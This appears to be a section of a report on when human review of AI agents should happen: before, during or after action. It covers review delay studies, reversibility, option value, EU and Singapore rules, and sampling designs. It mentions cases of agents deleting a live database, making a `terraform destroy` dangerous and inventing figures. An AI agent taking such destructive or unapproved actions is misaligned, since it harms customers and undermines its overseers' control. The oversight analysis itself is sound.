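Late review can improve early review, and this may be its greatest benefit. Epping and colleagues could correct people's estimates only because they had images with confirmed answers, which an organisation gets by following cases up. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that increase, since the study had no group without feedback.

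### Three months of reading students' chats

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, for a combined minimum of 480 over twelve weeks. The tutors could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. The researchers point out that nobody could have followed them all live.

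The workload was manageable, but the tutors disliked the task. Six of the eight described it as repetitive at a workshop after six weeks, and all eight did after twelve. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The comments mostly didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant once, in week nine, so a comment from week three would have taken six weeks to have any effect.

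The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as good in another. The researchers argue that no interface can solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Until then, there is no agreed set of errors to count. The study doesn't report a catch rate.

A filter that let tutors choose which chats to read was one of the most popular additions. It made the work more interesting, but the chats tutors choose aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. A course could ask tutors to read a few random chats each week and let them choose the rest.

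The researchers expect live monitoring to be dull in a different way, because attention can drift during long uneventful periods, but they didn't test this. Their study covered eight tutors on one course, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong with late review than of how often problems occur.

### What changes along with the delay

In real organisations, a later review usually differs from an earlier one in at least four other ways.

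A programmer may face dozens of approval prompts in a session, while an auditor reads only a sample of decisions. The auditor might catch a larger share of errors simply because there is less to read.

Zhu and Cai point out that people see different information at each stage. Someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a command the agent hasn't written yet. Changing the information can greatly affect what people approve, even when the timing stays the same. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt spelled out the consequences, though they also took longer to read it.

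**Skill.** Hospitals use residents at night and senior radiologists in the morning, so morning reviews may be better because the reviewers are more skilled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the right rating 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%.

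**Authority to act.** If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, Zhu and Cai call the exchange notification, not control. Citigroup's covering team saw the alerts in time but didn't pass them on. The tutors could comment on a bad answer but couldn't change the assistant. People with so little power may also read less carefully, which would make late review look worse for a reason unrelated to the delay.

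Comparing reviewers is more informative when one factor changes and another stays fixed. Moving a hospital's senior radiologists to the night shift would change the timing of their reviews but not their skill. Giving a company's auditors the power to halt a system would change their authority but not when they review. Comparing a tired resident at 3 am with a rested consultant at 9 am is less informative because they differ in skill and fatigue as well as timing.

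### The missing experiment

A direct test of how delay affects review quality would give the same errors to comparable reviewers at randomly assigned delays. No such published experiment on AI agents is known, though there may be one in medicine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes significant gaps in research on human oversight, with many controlled studies of artificial checking tasks but little evidence from real work.

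The closest studies compare ways of displaying an agent's work rather than different review delays. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants given the same task watched the same agent run, containing the same error, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Some had a chat window, and others also had a diagram of the agent's workflow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new interface helped people find errors in an agent's record of its steps. Either design could measure the effect of latency if researchers showed some participants the run immediately and others the same run a day or a month later.

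Delay alone might not change how well people review. A reviewer who is new to a case has no obvious reason to do better a day later with the same file, time and powers. The experiment therefore needs a second part, in which some of the delayed reviewers also experience changes that usually come with a delay. One group could learn the outcome, another could see a hundred similar cases, and a third could work from a record with pages missing. A further group could consist of people who had watched the agent run, to show how much they forget. Researchers would count false alarms as well as caught errors, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every decision.

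The experiment would need about 390 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 50%, and more if the same people reviewed several of them. If one case in 100 contained an error, each group would have to review 39,000 cases. Planting errors more densely would make the study smaller, but people notice common errors more easily, so the results would apply less well to real work. Companies with large review queues already have enough cases. They could plant harmless errors in low-risk cases and randomly vary how long each case waits for a reviewer.

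## Which harms can wait for review

Even without an experiment on delay alone, designers can often work out which errors a late review could still put right. The harm curve gives only part of the answer, because it doesn't show whether anyone would find the error or who would bear the harm that remains. Five questions cover both:

1. How fast does harm accumulate, compared with the total latency?
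2. Will anyone notice the error?
3. Does a remedy exist, and did someone prepare it before the error?
4. Whom does the remedy fail to restore?
5. What does waiting cost the people who need the correct outputs?

The table applies them to harms from the cases. The last column is a judgement about typical examples.

| Harm | Speed | Who might notice | Remedy | Who stays harmed | Cost of waiting | Latest useful review |
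|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow disease missed on a scan | Days to months | A second reader | Recall and treatment | Patients whom staff can't reach | Emergency patients go untreated | Next morning |
| Emergency missed in a message | Minutes to hours | Often nobody | Emergency care | Patients who deteriorate first | Possibly the patient's life | At once, after emergency advice has gone out |
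| Unsafe prescription renewal | Days, perhaps less for blood thinners | A physician with recent test results | Cancellation | Patients who have already had a bad reaction | Missed doses | Before the patient collects the pills |
| Intimate image shared without consent | Minutes to hours | The person shown, perhaps late | Removal | The person shown, because copies survive | Small for most lawful images | Soon after a report, with the image hidden meanwhile |
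| False news post | Half of reposts within about five hours | Readers | A note or removal | People who acted on it | True news goes stale | Within a few hours |
| Lawful news post removed | About a day | The author | Restoration | The author and the lost audience | Harmful posts stay up | Within hours |
| Deleted live database | Seconds | Users | A separate backup | Customers turned away meanwhile | A short pause | Before the command runs |
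| Leaked customer list | Seconds | Often nobody | None once someone has copied it | The customers | A short pause | Before the list leaves the company |
| Faulty code that nobody has run | None yet | Tests and reviewers | An edit | Nobody | A later improvement | Before release |
| Mistaken share orders | Seconds | Staff who watch positions | Resale at the market price | The firm, and others who traded at distorted prices | A missed price or an unhedged risk | Before trading, by automatic limits |

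Speed alone would give the wrong answer in some rows. Even a slow-growing tumour can wait only if someone has scheduled a second reading.

A remedy can also work for the company but not for its customers. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but people had already arrived to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent can affect people who don't operate it and didn't ask it to act. Those people need their own ways to learn of an error, challenge it and get a remedy. A designer who asks only whether the company can restore its data will rate too many actions as reversible.

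### Reversibility comes from design

The same act can be permanent in one system and easy to undo in another. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions, for example, gave users time to reverse them. The hold caused almost no inconvenience, since few people need a deletion to be final immediately.

Other designs limit how much harm an error can do before the next check. If nobody notices a wrong renewal, a patient with a 30-day supply takes the drug for a month before answering new questions, compared with three months for a 90-day supply. The shorter supply also means three times as many renewals to check and chances to run out of pills, so it makes most sense for riskier drugs.

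Spending limits work in a similar way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. This cap covers the whole batch, unlike Citigroup's limit on single orders, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong people if the total stayed within the cap.

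Rules for cancelling trades also make harm reversible, but someone else bears the loss, such as a firm that has already resold the shares it bought. A hold or a backup is usually better because it doesn't take anything away from people who relied on the original transaction.

### How reversible errors become permanent

Small errors that are easy to fix one at a time can add up to a harm that nobody can fully repair. Suppose a billing agent overcharges 1,000 customers a day by $2 each (the figures are invented), and a person must approve any charge above $100. None of the charges is large enough to need approval, and each refund would be simple. After a year, the agent has overcharged customers by $730,000 across 365,000 bills. Some customers have closed their accounts, and tracing one of them may cost more than the $2. As with trading orders, a limit on the total would prompt a human review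 much sooner.

Errors also become harder to undo once other people or programs act on them. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little. Correcting the figure takes seconds, but a supplier may already have shipped the goods. IMDA treats a change as harder to reverse if it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. A company can let an agent draft and revise freely inside its own systems, then require a check before anyone outside can rely on the result.

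### The value of keeping an option open

In the 1970s, economists developed a formal argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its value as wilderness was uncertain. Land left wild can be developed later, but development can't be undone, so waiting has extra value if people may learn more in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, gave the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

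The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to permanently delete old customer files. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody needs the files, in which case deleting them saves $100. If someone needs them, deleting them loses $500. In the first period, the company can delete the files or hold the command at a cost of $10. By the second period, a reviewer has had time to find out whether anyone needs them.

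Deleting now is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 on average, so an agent that decided by the average would delete. Waiting for a reviewer who can always tell whether the deletion is harmless is worth 0.9 × $100 − $10 = $80. The table adds cases with less reliable reviewers and with a backup, and assumes that reviewers never block a harmless deletion.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $40 |
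| Wait for a reviewer who catches every bad deletion | $80 |
| Wait for a reviewer who catches 60% | $60 |
| Wait for a reviewer who catches 14% | $37 |
| Delete now, with a backup that costs $20 to restore | $88 |

Holding the command is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of bad deletions. This fits a result in *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which shows that the value of keeping the option open can't exceed the value of the information that might arrive. If the reviewer approves without reading, no information arrives and the hold only delays the command.

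The last row shows why the timing of review depends so much on reversibility. If the company has a backup, it does best to delete now and correct mistakes later, provided someone notices them while the backup still exists.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also assumed information would arrive with time whatever the decision-maker did. Sometimes people learn about an AI system only by using it. They would then learn little by holding every output indefinitely, and more from a small release with close review.

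*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for waiting holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. An urgent patient is a practical example, because treatment next week can't make up for treatment missed tonight.

### When waiting closes options

Delay can be as irreversible as a wrong action, so the five questions apply to it too. Arrow and Fisher's landowner can still develop the land next year, but if a doctor holds back advice for a day, the patient may no longer be able to benefit from it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that companies should document what happens if an agent doesn't act, including how urgent the action is.

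If an intimate image stays up during review, other people can copy it. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems for making such images, refers to "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms". Hiding a reported image until a moderator decides is much easier to reverse than letting it spread.

How sure the platform must be depends on the two harms. If *p* is the chance that the report is right, hiding the image is better when

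*p* × harm from leaving it up > (1 − *p*) × harm from wrongly hiding it.

Suppose leaving an unlawful image up for an hour does 50 times as much harm as wrongly hiding a lawful one for an hour. Hiding a reported image before review is then the better choice if the probability that it is unlawful is above about 2%. The ratio is a value judgement, and it would be much lower for a news photograph that someone reports in order to suppress it. A low threshold also encourages false reports, so the platform would need to review hidden images quickly.

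While a case waits for review, it is therefore safer to stop the agent's command and hide the image, but to let the emergency advice through. In some cases, neither blocking nor allowing the decision is safe. A patient on a blood thinner may bleed if a renewal is wrong and may get a clot if the pills run out. A few days' supply while a physician checks the case would reduce both risks but wouldn't remove either.

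### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no general deadline for it. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to override or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

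Only one provision requires human review before action. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation of the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for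 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so how it applies to them is open to interpretation. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action only afterwards is not enough if doing so leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company would then need something faster, such as a confirmation prompt or an undo function. They don't read Article 14 as requiring approval before every irreversible action.

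That reading fits the text well, since a right to reverse an output means little if nobody can reverse it, and the word "proportionate" leaves room for trivial cases. But the paper's examples of irreversible actions include changing live databases and releasing code, which companies can often undo if they have prepared. The test also leaves out purely commercial losses. An agent that wipes out a car rental firm's bookings may do great damage without endangering anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

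Other papers draw different conclusions from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't effective enough, companies would have to build in limits before it runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every action to a person would technically comply with the article but defeat its purpose. No court has settled these questions, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues.

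### Singapore's guidance for agents

IMDA's framework is voluntary but more specific about timing. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour, and actions that exceed limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase price.

A list of action types is easier to apply than Nannini and colleagues' test of remaining risk, but it also includes many harmless actions. A $5 refund counts as a payment, for example, and asking a person to approve thousands of such refunds could cause approval fatigue. IMDA recognises this risk and advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Those figures can indicate a problem but, like Claude Code's approval rate, they don't measure how many errors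 reviewers miss.

### Holding a few actions and sampling the rest

In a mixed design, people approve the few irreversible actions in advance, monitor those whose harm builds up over minutes, and review a sample of the rest afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them irreversible, and each review lasts three minutes. Reviewing everything would take 500 hours, while reviewing the 100 irreversible actions and 1% of the others would take about ten hours.

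IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, after the user confirms | Biweekly audit of a sample |
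| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections | The agent | An engineer approves the fix first |
| 10% | Live software releases, changes to permissions | People | The agent isn't involved |

Nannini and colleagues propose that software track which steps depend on an action held for review, pause only those, and let the others continue. An accounting agent could wait for approval of one payment while it reconciles the remaining invoices. Once the reviewer decides, the software would check the paused steps against current data, since prices or balances may have changed. Because waiting for approval then delays less work, the company has less reason to loosen its approval rules.

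### When the sorting is wrong

Mixed designs depend on someone, or some program, sorting actions correctly before they run. The share of harmful irreversible actions that people stop is

share held for review × reviewers' catch rate.

In a hypothetical example, if a system holds 95% of harmful AI decisions for human review and reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop 57% of all harmful decisions. If the system holds only 70%, reviewers stop 42% at the same catch rate, and even perfect reviewers couldn't stop more than 70%.

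Dayos's categories show how easily the sorting can go wrong. An engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to customer records, that person can copy them long before the next audit. The case study still calls access requests fully reversible. Granting access is also hard to distinguish from changing permissions, which Dayos reserves for people. The agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity, and the case study doesn't report how often it chooses the wrong category.

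Sorting by type of action is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues note that even a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Tencent's coding tool CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, prompts the user again about a command they have already approved if a later version looks suspicious. That helps when the text of the command changes, but it wouldn't have helped Grigorev, whose `terraform destroy` became dangerous because the agent had replaced a file earlier.

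Nannini and colleagues want the level of oversight set for each individual action, based on live information as well as the type of action. For example, a credit decision close to the cut-off would get more scrutiny than a clear one. They say that no existing system for controlling agents does this fully. Such a system would also have the same weakness as any sorting done by the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may misjudge the risk too. Tests on ordinary actions could then overstate how many harmful actions would be held for review.

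Reviewing a random sample of the actions sorted as safe gives some protection against sorting errors. In the example with 10,000 actions a day, three days of sampling would cover about 300 actions. If none turned out to be irreversible, the true share of irreversible actions could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 a day, which is as many as the design holds for approval.

IMDA advises companies to block an action by default if no approval policy covers it or the approver can't be reached. This suits deletions and payments, but would be dangerous for an agent that relays reports of medical emergencies, so the default should depend on whether acting or waiting is harder to undo. Companies also need to reassess which harms can wait for review when the surrounding system changes. If a company cuts its backup period from 28 days to seven, a monthly audit that used to catch wrong deletions in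 time will now find some of them after the last backup is gone.
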